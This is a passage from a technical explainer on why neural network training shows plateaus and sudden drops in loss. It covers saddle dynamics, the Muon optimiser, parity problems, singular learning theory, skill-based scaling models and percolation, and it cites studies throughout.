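| 3 | 0.288 | 0.254 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.749 | 0.032 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.957 | 0.001 | 0.04 |

With a learning rate of 0.001, each unit of time takes 1,000 gradient steps. The loss falls by about 1 per cent in the first thousand steps and by 88 per cent in the fourth thousand. The learning rate is constant, but the length of a step also depends on the gradient, so at their fastest the weights move about twelve times as far per step as at the start.

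A smaller starting value makes the plateau longer but doesn't change how long the drop takes. Cutting u₀ from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ moves the midpoint of the rise from 3.45 to 6.91, but the rise still takes 2.2.

The plateau comes from multiplying two small weights, not from the difficulty of the task. A network with a single weight w and the loss ½(s − w)² can compute the same functions, but it has no plateau because w changes at a rate of s − w, which is greatest at the start. There is also no plateau if a starts at 1 and only b is tiny, because b grows quickly from the first step.

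With two layers, the drop isn't very abrupt. For the rise to take only 1 per cent as long as the wait for the midpoint, u₀ would have to be about 10⁻¹⁹¹. Adding a third weight makes the drop much more abrupt, because each weight's rate of change then contains the product of the other two, which are both small. If three equal weights start at 0.01, their product is again 10⁻⁶, but the midpoint comes at about 99 instead of 6.9, and the rise still takes only about 2.0. Singh and colleagues proposed that the three parts of the induction circuit depend on each other in the same way.

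### Learning one pattern at a time

Larger linear networks can learn several patterns, each with its own S-curve. Singular value decomposition splits the relationship between inputs and outputs into independent patterns, or modes, and gives each one a strength s. Saxe and colleagues showed that with uncorrelated inputs and suitably arranged starting weights, the modes do not interact. Each follows the equation above, so a mode that is twice as strong takes roughly half as long to learn.

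For example, suppose a network learns the properties of a robin, a trout, a daisy and a pine. The animals move and the plants have roots. In addition, the robin flies, the trout swims, the daisy has petals and the pine has needles. The broad patterns, one for animals and one for plants, have a strength of √3 (about 1.73). The finer patterns that separate the robin from the trout and the daisy from the pine have a strength of 1. If every mode starts at 10⁻⁶, the broad patterns reach their midpoint at time 4.1 and the finer ones at 6.9.

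The loss falls from 4 to 1, pauses, and then falls to 0. During the pause, the network outputs 1 for "moves" and 0.5 for both "flies" and "swims", whether the input is the robin or the trout. Small children also learn broad categories before narrow ones. According to the review *Neural networks* (2023), a 2019 analysis by Saxe and others found that deep linear networks reproduce this order, along with some of the mistaken beliefs that children hold while learning.

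Saxe and colleagues tested how far the exact solution applies by training networks on 32 items with 1,000 features, generated from a branching family tree. They started from small random weights, which do not meet the solution's conditions. The strength of each mode still followed the predicted curve fairly closely, with some delay, in both linear networks and networks that use the nonlinear function tanh. The researchers warned that the match for nonlinear networks probably depends on the task.

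### From one saddle to the next

In the two-weight network, the gradient is zero when a and b are both zero, but this point is not a minimum. The loss falls if both weights grow in the same direction and rises if they grow in opposite directions. Mathematicians call such a point a saddle, and the loss surface around it is shaped like a mountain pass. The pause in the animals-and-plants example also happens near a saddle, where the network has learned the broad patterns but has barely begun to learn the finer ones. Training that slows down near one saddle after another is called saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

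*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) proves that the wait near each saddle grows with the logarithm of 1/ρ, where ρ is the size of the starting parameters, while the move to the next saddle takes about the same time however small ρ is. As ρ shrinks, the drop therefore becomes shorter relative to the wait, and it would become a true jump only in the limit as ρ goes to zero. This resembles a phase transition in physics, which is defined by a window that narrows as the number of particles grows.

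*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) explains why many types of network have such saddles. Suppose a network that is too narrow for its task is trained until its loss can fall no further. A wider network can implement the same solution, for example by keeping its extra units (neurons, image filters or attention heads, depending on the architecture) at zero, and its gradient there is also zero. This point is usually a saddle, because the wider network could reduce its loss by using the extra units. On each plateau, the wide network behaves like a narrower one, and the loss drops when it starts using one or a few more units.

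In linear networks, the data determine which pattern the network learns next, because stronger patterns grow faster. In a simplified form of attention, small differences between the heads' starting values matter more. Growth there roughly follows the rule dv/dt = v², which gives v(t) = 1/(1/v₀ − t). If one head starts at 0.010 and another at 0.009, they reach 1.0 and 0.08 at time 99. An 11 per cent lead has become a twelvefold difference, so the first head finishes learning when the other has hardly begun.

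Zhang and colleagues predicted from this difference that adding heads would shorten the plateaus in attention, because the largest starting values would be closer together, but that widening a linear network would make little difference. They also predicted that making all the patterns equally strong would eliminate the later plateaus in a linear network but only shorten them in attention. Simulations confirmed both predictions. The researchers were also right that a linear network with large but simply structured starting weights would improve at once and plateau later, a type of loss curve they believed nobody had reported before.

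The theory does more than describe known curves, but its tests used small two-layer networks. It also fails under some conditions. Networks with large random starting weights generally don't pass close to saddles, and tanh networks probably don't follow the full sequence. With intermediate starting weights, the plateaus become less distinct, although simpler solutions still tend to come first.

Deeper networks are harder to analyze, and *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes it as an open problem to prove that saddle-to-saddle dynamics continues throughout their training. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) worked out part of the first escape, from the saddle where all weights are zero. In the fastest escape direction, one pattern dominates the deeper layers. Its strength in layer ℓ exceeds that of any other pattern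 by a factor of at least ℓ^(1/4), which is 2 in the sixteenth layer. This result supports the idea that deep networks also start with simple solutions, but it does not show what they do at later saddles.

### A different optimiser can remove the plateaus

All this assumes plain gradient descent, in which steps shrink when the gradient does. Muon, a newer optimiser, rescales the update to each weight matrix so that it has about the same size in every direction it affects. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analysed a simplified version of Muon and found that it avoids the saddles.

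In the two-weight network, if every step has the same size, a and b both grow in proportion to time, so their product is u = t² when they start near zero. It reaches s at time √s, however small the starting weights were. In the animals-and-plants example, the finer patterns would be complete at time 1 and the broad ones at 1.32. All the patterns grow together and the weaker ones finish first, the opposite of the order under gradient descent.

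Learning patterns simultaneously is faster, but learning them one at a time can help a network find structure that they share. Dragutinović and colleagues built a network with seven sources of input and seven types of output, connected through one shared layer. Each source encoded the numbers 1 to 4 in its own way, and the task was the same for every combination of source and output. During training, each source appeared with only two of the seven outputs. Networks trained by gradient descent on small batches also gave correct answers for the combinations they never saw. Networks trained with simplified Muon learned the training combinations perfectly but failed on the others.

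Muon can also generalise better than gradient descent. In another experiment, each training image of a handwritten digit contained a single added pixel whose position identified the digit. When the pixel was faint, gradient descent relied mainly on the digit itself for longer than Muon did, so it did better on images without the pixel. Muon did better when the pixel was bright enough to be the stronger pattern.

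These results matter for large models because, as Dragutinović and colleagues note, the developers of DeepSeek-V4 used Muon. We can't assume that a theory in which small gradients cause long plateaus applies to such a model. Adam, the more common optimiser, also partly offsets small gradients, because it divides each parameter's gradient by its recent typical size. But plateaus still occur with Adam, including in transformers that learn the parity problem below. This may be because random variation between batches can be much larger than the useful part of the gradient. Adam then divides by the size of the noise, and the useful part remains small.

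### Progress that the loss does not show

In a parity problem, the input is a string of n values, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The network has to find which k inputs matter. If these are inputs 3, 17 and 40, a rule that multiplies inputs 3, 17 and 41 matches the label exactly half the time, the same as a rule with all three wrong. With n = 50 and k = 3 there are 19,600 possible sets, and the accuracy of a wrong guess doesn't depend on how many of its inputs are correct.

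In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many types of network on such problems, mostly with new random examples at every step. Nearly all of them showed a long plateau followed by a rapid fall in errors. Two results suggest that the networks were not simply searching at random until they found the right inputs. A random search would sometimes succeed early, but none of a million training runs succeeded near the start. The length of the plateau also depended much more on the starting parameters than on which random examples followed.

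The gradient turns out to contain information that the loss does not reveal. Consider a single neuron that adds up all its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. All its weights start at 1. With the loss that Barak and colleagues used for this example, the gradient for weight i is

−average of (label × xᵢ), counting examples with a negative sum as zero

If input i is relevant, it also appears in the label. Since xᵢ² = 1, the two copies cancel, leaving a product of k − 1 inputs. If input i is irrelevant, nothing cancels and the product has k + 1 inputs. The sign of the sum correlates more strongly with a product of fewer inputs, so the gradient is larger for the relevant weights. With 11 inputs, two of them relevant, the gradient's size is 0.123 for each relevant weight and 0.014 for each irrelevant one.

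The right inputs therefore have an advantage from the first step. But as n and k grow, this advantage shrinks and becomes hard to distinguish from noise in a small batch. In this example, detecting it reliably takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples. Over many steps the relevant weights grow larger than the others, but accuracy stays close to chance until those weights are large enough to work together. Barak and colleagues tracked the furthest any weight had moved from its starting value. This distance grew gradually throughout the plateau, and it grew differently when they trained a network on random labels.

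The researchers also proved that a long plateau occurs in an idealised network that multiplies k sums, each containing one relevant input. Each relevant weight changes at a rate equal to the product of the other k − 1 relevant weights, as in the early growth of the two- and three-weight networks above. If k is at least 3, the share of training time in which the network gets at least 49 per cent of examples wrong approaches 100 per cent as n grows. The proof uses continuous training without noise, so the plateau can't result from waiting for a lucky step.

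Barak and colleagues' proof for a more ordinary network requires batches large enough for a single gradient step to identify the relevant inputs, which makes them enormous. In practice, networks learned small parity problems even from one example at a time, which the theory does not fully explain. Some wide networks with a different activation function improved steadily from the start, so a parity problem doesn't guarantee a plateau. Barak and colleagues left open how often tasks such as language modelling or programming contain subproblems like parity, where partial solutions bring no improvement.

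### When a more complex solution becomes worthwhile

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, approaches sudden change from a different direction. It considers all possible parameter values at once and uses Bayesian statistics to calculate how probable each region of them is after n training examples. The most probable region is the one with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

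F = nL + λ log n

L is the lowest average loss in the region, and λ measures the complexity of the solution there. Higher loss and higher complexity both make a region less probable, but the loss term grows with n, while the complexity term grows only with log n. A simpler solution is therefore more probable when there is little data, but a more accurate one becomes more probable with enough data, even if it is more complex.

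The switch comes when n times the difference in loss equals log n times the difference in complexity. If the complex solution has a loss lower by 0.01 and a λ higher by 5, the two solutions are equally probable at about 4,170 examples. Ignoring the smaller terms the formula leaves out, the simple solution is about 330 times as probable at 3,500 examples, and the complex one is about 1,650 times as probable at 5,000. The odds reverse quickly even though F changes smoothly for both solutions.

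Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced λ as a measure of complexity for deep networks. It describes how quickly good parameter values become scarce as the standard rises. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter values whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, leaving aside a possible logarithmic factor,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ

where c is a constant. For a single parameter w with loss w², the volume is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ is ½. If the loss is w⁴, the bottom of the valley is flatter and λ is ¼. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the volume to a hundredth in the first valley and only to a tenth in the second. A low λ means that the network can vary in many ways without losing accuracy, so it needs less precise parameters.

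This also explains the logarithm in the free energy. With n examples, it is possible to detect differences in loss of about 1/n. The volume of parameters that remain about equally good is then proportional to n^(−λ), and its negative logarithm is λ log n plus a constant.

### Stages in small transformers

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a transformer, so researchers estimate it by making small random changes to a checkpoint's parameters, with a pull towards low loss, and measuring how much the loss rises on average. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They divided the run into stages at the points where the estimate briefly levelled off, then looked for changes within each stage.

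| Training steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens, and the use of position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads, the first part of the induction circuit |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads, with a rise in in-context learning |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

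The heads that later formed the induction circuit had already begun to exchange information in the second stage, before their attention patterns changed. Runs with other random seeds had similar stages. Unlike the progress measures for grokking, the estimate of λ doesn't require knowing the finished mechanism.

There is moderate evidence that these boundaries are meaningful. The model's predictions came closest to simple two-token statistics right around the first boundary. This is stronger evidence than a change falling within a stage, which any change must do because the stages cover the whole run. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that changes in λ cause the changes in the model.

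They also found stages that neither theory explains well. The estimate fell while the language model was forming its previous-token heads, and during much of the training of a second transformer, which learned to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its input. In those stages, the second model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, and many of the weights in its final normalisation layer went to zero. Saddle-to-saddle theory describes networks that become more complex. The free-energy formula allows a network to become simpler at the same loss, but it doesn't explain why this happened when it did.

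### Can these theories say when a change will come?

The free energy describes what an ideal Bayesian learner would believe after n examples. Gradient descent instead moves a single set of parameters, which may take a long time to reach a better region. A theory that predicts when a transition will happen must therefore also account for the path between solutions.

*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tests whether the change in free energy predicts how long grokking takes. The idea comes from chemistry, where the Arrhenius equation relates reaction speed to energy. Of 500 small networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked, and among these the change in free energy explained only a small part of the variation in timing. In a second experiment, on tiny networks that go through several transitions, the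 direction of the relationship depended on how Lakkapragada identified the transitions.

This is a weak test of the theory. In chemistry, a reaction's speed depends on the height of the energy barrier between two states, not on their difference in energy. Lakkapragada suggests estimating such barriers in future work. The test also used the free energy of the finished network, which nobody could know before the network grokked.

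A more specific Bayesian theory has done better on one part of the induction circuit. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) derives a sudden transition in how a one-layer attention network learns to copy as the amount of training data grows, and confirms it by Bayesian sampling and ordinary training with Adam. With standard attention the transition is first-order, like boiling, where a system jumps from one state to another. With simplified linear attention, the copying pattern appears at a critical point and grows smoothly from there. Results for simplified attention may therefore understate how abruptly a real attention head forms. However, the theory covers changes in the amount of training data, not the number of training steps.

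*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) comes closer to predicting when a change will occur. It uses a Bayesian model, based on a similar balance between accuracy and complexity, for transformers that can solve a task in two ways. In one task, each sequence consists of balls drawn from an urn. The network can work out the mixture of balls from the sequence itself or memorise the urns that occur in training. Some networks generalise first and switch to memorising later. For a given number of urns, the model predicts when in training the switch should occur. Most of the observed times agreed with the model, but the last two did not, because the networks moved towards memorising more slowly than predicted.

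Such predictions require knowing both strategies in advance, which is possible for urns but not for most abilities of a language model. The local learning coefficient doesn't require this, but the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that researchers have so far used it only to identify transitions after training, not to predict them. It also reports that nobody has fully established whether saddle-to-saddle dynamics explains how attention heads specialise in realistic transformers.

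## How can many sudden gains add up to a smooth loss curve?

Circuits and abilities often appear within a short stretch of training, yet the total loss of a large language model usually falls smoothly, both during training and as model size increases. This can happen if a model learns a very large number of separate skills, each suddenly but at a different time. The total loss averages over all the skills, so the individual jumps aren't visible in it.

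### The quantisation model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a formula. They call the skills "quanta", after the small packets in which energy comes in quantum physics. A skill in this sense can be a single fact or a procedure such as adding two numbers. They assume that:

- a network has either learned a skill completely or not at all;
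- networks learn the most useful skills first;
- the frequency with which text requires a skill falls as a power law in the skill's rank.

Let p_k be the probability that predicting a random token requires skill number k. The last assumption says that

p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ

where α is a positive constant and ζ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the simplest version, each token requires only one skill, and lacking that skill adds a fixed amount Δ to the loss on the token. A network that has learned the first n skills then has an excess loss, above the lowest possible, of

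Δ × Σ_(k>n) p_k ≈ (Δ/ζ) ∫_n^∞ x^(−(α+1)) dx = Δ n^(−α) / (αζ)

This is a power law in n. For α = 1 and Δ = 1, ζ is about 1.645 and the sum gives:

| Skills learned | Excess loss | Share of the excess that the next skill removes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.058 | 8.7% |
| 100 | 0.0060 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.00061 | 0.1% |

Learning ten times as many skills always cuts the excess loss to about a tenth. Each new skill still causes a sudden drop, but the drop is only about α/n of the remaining excess, so the total loss curve looks smooth once the network has learned a few hundred skills.

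Michaud and colleagues connect n with model size by supposing that every skill takes up the same number of parameters. Then n is proportional to N, the model's total number of parameters, and the excess loss falls as N^(−α). They also suppose that a network needs a minimum number of examples to learn a skill. If the minimum is 100 and α is 1, about 16,000 tokens of text contain enough examples of skill 10, but skill 100 takes about 1.6 million. A hundred times as much data therefore brings ten times as many skills, and in general the excess loss falls as the amount of data raised to the power −α/(α+1). *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) adds that rereading the same text doesn't provide new rare skills, so model size and the amount of unique text together limit what a network can learn.

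### Parity problems and Pythia

Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on data designed to have the structure it assumes. They combined 500 parity problems, each with a label that depended on three of 100 input bits. Extra bits indicated which problem to solve, and the frequencies of the problems followed a power law with α = 0.4. The loss on each problem stayed flat and then dropped, generally earlier for more frequent problems, while the average over all 500 fell smoothly.

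The details fitted less well. In theory, a problem half as common should take twice as long to learn, but it took only about 1.75 times as long. As a result, the average loss fell as a power law in training time, with an exponent of about 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantisation model usually underestimates this exponent. The paper proposes a "Domino" model with equal exponents for model size and training time, which seems closer to published scaling laws.

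Training on even a single parity problem produces a long plateau, so this experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but not that it operates in language models. To look for evidence there, Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. Average loss followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083 for the six smallest models, but the largest did not fit the trend. At this exponent, a network would need about 4,200 times as many skills to halve its excess loss.

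The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues borrow terms from genetics, calling a token "monogenic" if predicting it depends on a single skill and "polygenic" if it depends on many.

Michaud and colleagues also tried to identify the skills. If learning to predict two tokens would change the same parameters, the network probably predicts them by the same mechanism, so they grouped 10,000 tokens by the similarity of their gradients in the smallest model. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing a sequence of numbers. According to the theory, group size should fall with rank as a power law with an exponent of −1.083. They measured −1.24, which they consider compatible because the method's uncertainty is at least 0.2.

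This is a weak test because its margin of error covers very different scaling laws. With an exponent of −1.083, ten times as many skills would cut the excess loss by 17 per cent, and with −1.24 they would cut it by 42 per cent. The same method gave an exponent of about −1.1 for the parity problems, where the true value was −1.4.

### Why small models miss rare skills

In the quantisation model, a small network misses rare skills because it runs out of capacity. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small network can also fail to learn a rare task that it could perform well if it trained on little else.

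They begin with a simplified linear network that has room for N features and learns a mixture of tasks. They prove that the best such network keeps the N features with the highest utility, which is the frequency of a task multiplied by how much of the task the feature explains. Suppose that one task makes up 95 per cent of the examples and another 5 per cent, and that the features of each task, in order, explain amounts in the ratio 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, 1/25. The first four features of the common task have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, while the best feature of the rare task has a utility of 0.05. A network with room for four features therefore uses all four for the common task, although the fourth contributes very little. If the network had room for a fifth feature, that one would go to the rare task.

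This competition produces a cycle of learning and forgetting. When a batch contains examples of the rare task, the gradient step strengthens a feature that helps with it. In a small network, the common tasks still have unlearned features that compete for the same parameters, so the following steps erase the gain. A large network has little left to learn about the common tasks. Huang and colleagues prove that the gradient from the common tasks is at most 2√(cδ), where c is a constant and δ is the part of those tasks the network has not learned. If δ falls by a factor of 100, this limit falls by a factor of 10, and the rare feature can last until the next example arrives.

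To test this, they withheld the rare task for many steps, up to 1,280 in one case, and then supplied all the missing examples in a single batch, which kept the task's average frequency the same. Narrow networks briefly learned the rare task after each such batch but lost it before the next. Wide networks kept part of what they had learned and added to it.

Huang and colleagues then trained models of the openly available OLMo design, with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They mixed in examples of two invented tasks that used arbitrary tokens as symbols. The tasks were modular addition and comparing two symbols according to a hidden order. The frequency of these examples ranged from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies. They also improved on pairs that never occurred in training,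 so they had not merely memorised more examples.

Timing mattered here as well. The models learned the comparison task less well from 100 examples in every hundredth batch than from one example in every batch, although the average frequency was the same. This is hard to explain if a network's size only determines how many skills fit into it.

The gradients are less direct and weaker evidence of forgetting than the experiments with long gaps. Huang and colleagues measured how closely the updates from ordinary text aligned with the direction that would improve the comparison task, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average was almost exactly zero in the 1-billion-parameter model, with a spread of 0.02, and 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model, with a spread of 0.09. Ordinary text therefore disturbed the relevant parameters much more in the small model. But a positive average would, if anything,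 help this rare task, so these figures alone do not show that ordinary text erased it.

If the account is right, making a task more common in the training text may be a more efficient way to teach it than enlarging the model. Huang and colleagues did not test models above 4 billion parameters or models trained for unusually long. They also present forgetting as one of several reasons why size helps.

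### Different models learn skills in a similar order

In the quantisation model, skills are independent, so their usefulness alone determines the order in which a network learns them. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* that skills also build on one another. Their "implicit curriculum hypothesis" is that pretraining follows a stable order that is similar across models, with simple tasks learned before the tasks that combine them.

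The researchers wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 composite ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested openly available models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters at about 20 checkpoints each, and recorded when accuracy on each task first passed 80 per cent. They compared the orders in which models learned the tasks by rank correlation, which is 1 if two orders are the same and about 0 if they are unrelated. Over 45 pairs of models, the correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. The models learned copying first, then simple changes to words, then translation and other tasks that require knowledge, and finally harder or composite tasks.

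This agreement is impressive because the models came from four families with different training data. It is compatible with the finding that individual abilities appear at widely different times in runs with different seeds, since two models can learn at different speeds and still follow much the same order. But part of the correlation may arise because Liu and colleagues put all the tasks that a model never learned into a tie for last place, so two models agree on the tasks that neither learned. The correlations also dropped substantially when the threshold was a fraction of each model's own best score.

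In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task appeared no earlier than either of its components. In 19 cases it appeared before one of them, and in 3 it appeared before both. Composite tasks tend to appear later, but this alone doesn't show that a model builds them out of the simple ones. If a model gets each of two steps right 85 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets both right only 72 per cent of the time. The composite task would then pass the 80 per cent mark later than its components even if the model had learned all the necessary skills at the same time.

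Liu and colleagues also found signs that composite tasks share something beyond their components. They could reconstruct a composite task's learning curve fairly well from the curves of tasks with similar internal representations. When they used only simple tasks, the average error rose in every model, by a mean of 13.5 percentage points of accuracy.

### When a task requires several skills at once

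Combining skills also changes the shape of the learning curve. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues studied this in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), using small diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. The images showed circles or triangles that were red or blue and large or small. They trained the models on only four of the eight combinations and checked when the models could produce the other four.

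In an experiment by Okawa and colleagues, an image model learned to generate combinations that differed from a training image in one property at around the 20th pass through the data. At around the 40th, it suddenly learned to generate a small blue triangle, which differed in two. The researchers scored each image by multiplying the probabilities, from three separate classifiers, that its shape, colour and size were right. The model had already mostly mastered shape and size, but the product stayed low until it learned to change the colour. When the researchers added the three scores instead, progress looked smooth. Exact-match scoring of long answers also multiplies probabilities, but for tokens rather than skills.

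They illustrate the effect with a formula. Suppose a network has a probability q of learning each basic skill at every step and never forgets one. The probability that it has learned all n skills after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − q)^t)^n

For q = 0.01, this gives:

| Steps | One skill | Five skills | Ten skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 200 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
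| 300 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| 400 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.83 |

Okawa and colleagues describe the curves for larger n as much sharper. They are sharper relative to the wait before the rise, but not in absolute terms. The rise from 10 to 90 per cent takes about 219 steps for one skill and 296 for ten. The rise for ten skills looks more sudden because almost nothing happens in the first 100 steps. On a logarithmic axis, the rise spans a 22-fold increase in training steps for one skill and less than a threefold increase for ten.

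The wait grows slowly with the number of skills. The chance of success reaches one half after 69 steps for one skill, 269 for ten and 495 for a hundred. Tasks that combine many skills can therefore become possible soon after tasks that combine a few, which might explain why several abilities sometimes appear at about the same scale. But the formula assumes that a network learns its skills independently and at the same rate, whereas in the experiment with coloured shapes a single slow skill delayed everything.

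### Percolation

Multiplication applies when a task has a fixed list of parts. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) describes another way for small gains to combine, in which a network connects separate pieces of knowledge until it can infer things it has never seen.

Researchers trained a transformer on an artificial language with 900 things and 18,000 properties, divided equally into ten classes. Any property of a class can in principle apply to anything in that class, but the training sentences include only some of the pairs. For example, the training sentences may include "a man walks", "a man is stoic" and "a lawyer walks". Because "walks" connects the man with the lawyer, the network could infer that a lawyer can be stoic. If nothing connects either of them with a telephone, it has no basis for inferring that a telephone can be stoic.

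One can draw this as a graph with a dot for every thing and every property, and a line for every pair the network has learned. Percolation theory, which physicists developed for problems such as water seeping through porous rock, describes what happens as lines appear at random. At first there are only small islands. Once the number of lines passes about

√(E × K)

where E is the number of things and K the number of properties, one large cluster forms and grows quickly. Each class in the experiment has 90 things and 1,800 properties, so the threshold is about 402 lines out of 162,000 possible pairs. By the standard formulas for random graphs, 201 lines would connect only about 0.2 per cent of all pairs, directly or indirectly. With 804 lines, a network would have learned only 0.5 per cent of the pairs directly, but about a third of all pairs would be connected.

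A product needs every factor, but in percolation two dots can be connected by many different routes, so no particular line is essential. A product of smooth curves is also smooth, with no special point, whereas percolation has a threshold that becomes sharper as the graph grows, as a phase transition in the strict sense requires. The large cluster still grows continuously from nothing, so an ideal curve would show a kink rather than a jump. Percolation theory also predicts how the threshold should move when the data change.

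Lubana and colleagues tested this last prediction. Their transformer learned the grammar within about 100 steps, and at around step 1,000 it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together. After roughly 10,000 steps, its accuracy at matching things with descriptions began to climb from about 15 per cent, and it reached between 30 and 35 per cent. They estimate that memorised pairs alone could have given at most 20 per cent. When they changed the number of properties, K, the number of steps before this climb began changed in proportion to √K, as the theory predicts, so four times as many properties doubled it.

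The match is good evidence that the amount of connected knowledge matters, but the theory doesn't specify how many sentences a network needs to learn one line of the graph, so it can predict how the threshold moves but not the step at which it comes. The theory also failed on a related task, putting scrambled descriptive sentences in order. This ability appeared at a time proportional to K^(3/2), so with four times as many properties it took eight times as long to appear. With twice as many things in the language, the exponent rose to nearly 2. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for this, but they suspect that the network has to learn a further mechanism for reordering words.

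### Does a network learn each skill whole?

Michaud and colleagues say the riskiest assumption of their quantisation model is that networks learn everything in discrete units. Predictions for most of the tokens they examined improved gradually, and they concede that it may be simpler to treat learning as smooth than to assume that most tokens depend on many hidden skills. A gradual curve cannot refute the quantisation model if any such curve can count as the sum of enough small jumps.

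Sudden and gradual learning of individual skills can also produce the same power law. Suppose a network learns every skill gradually, at a speed proportional to that skill's frequency, so that the remaining loss from skill k after time t is p_k f(p_k t), where f is any function that falls smoothly and fast enough from 1 to 0. Replacing the sum over skills by an integral gives a total loss proportional to t^(−α/(α+1)). The quantisation model gives the same exponent for sudden learning. The exponent depends on how common the skills are, and the shape of f affects only the constant in front.

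The duration of each drop in loss is more informative. If learning is gradual in this sense, a skill that starts to improve ten times as late should also take ten times as long to learn. The patterns in the two-layer linear networks discussed earlier behave this way, since halving a pattern's strength doubles both the time before learning takes off and the time it then takes. If a network instead learns each skill all at once, late drops could be as short as early ones.

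Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, measured these drops in more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and as many as 300 billion tokens. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss on each token in a validation set and called the middle of its steepest part the token's learning time, τ. If all the drops have the same shape g, the total loss falls at the rate

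rate at time t ≈ ∫ p(τ) g(t − τ) dτ

where p(τ) describes how many tokens have each learning time. They found that the drops did have similar shapes whether they came early or late, and that the number of tokens with a given learning time fell roughly as a power law. Putting these two findings together reproduced the rate at which the total loss fell, and did so for training time, data and model size alike.

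This is the best evidence so far that a smooth loss curve can consist of many short drops in a realistic model, and the similar widths are evidence against the gradual account. But some of the agreement was inevitable, because the total loss is the average of the token losses, and any set of well-fitting curves would average out to it. It is more informative that one shared shape fit almost as well as a separate shape for every token. The fit also assigns every token a learning time, the midpoint of its S-shaped curve, even when the token's loss falls slowly or in several stages. Wang and colleagues say they use the curve to pick out the main drop in noisy data and do not claim that learning follows it exactly.

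A further experiment gave more weight to texts with many tokens due to be learned in a chosen part of the run, and the validation loss fell 11 per cent faster. Learning times evidently help in choosing data, but they could do so even if each drop in loss were fairly gradual.

A token is also not a skill, because predicting it may require several skills, and one skill may help with millions of tokens. Other observations would bear more directly on whether skills are discrete:

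- Michaud and colleagues suggest training several seeds at each model size. If every network has either mastered a "monogenic" token or made no progress on it, the skill is probably discrete. If all the networks of a middling size are partly successful, it is not.
- Disabling the components behind one skill should return the loss on its tokens to roughly the level before the drop, and leave other skills alone.
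- Making one skill more common in the data should bring its drop forward without stretching it out.

In the experiments on adding long numbers, networks of the same size either succeeded or largely failed, which fits the first of these predictions. But these experiments cover only one procedure, and learning to add may be more all-or-nothing than learning to write in a certain style.

### Power laws without skills

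Some explanations of power-law loss don't involve separate skills. One treats a network as approximating a smooth function. Suppose the data vary along d independent directions and a network with N parameters divides this space into about N small regions. The distance between neighbouring regions shrinks as N^(−1/d), and if the error is proportional to that distance, it follows the same power law. With ten dimensions, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many parameters. Every prediction gets slightly better at each step, and none has to improve suddenly.

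Yizhou Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* instead starts from the fact that language models represent many more features than they have dimensions. The features overlap and interfere with each other, but less so in a wider network. The loss from this interference is inversely proportional to the width, so doubling the width halves it. Another part of the loss falls because successive layers average out each other's errors, much as repeated measurements do.

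*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) combines the smooth approximation account with the quantisation model. It uses percolation theory to model the data, which can form many separate clusters or one connected whole. When the data form separate clusters, the quantisation model's formulas appear as a limiting case. Even then, the theory suggests that a network learns its skills gradually and in parallel.

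## How far do the parameters move when behaviour changes?

Subtracting one checkpoint from another shows how far a network's parameters moved, but that distance does not reliably indicate how much its behaviour changed. The parameters can change enormously without altering any of the network's answers, and training just 13 numbers can raise a language model's score on a mathematics test by 15 percentage points.

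There are four common ways to measure the difference between two checkpoints θ₀ and θ₁:

- Distance is ‖θ₁ − θ₀‖, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The share of parameters altered is the number that differ, divided by the total.
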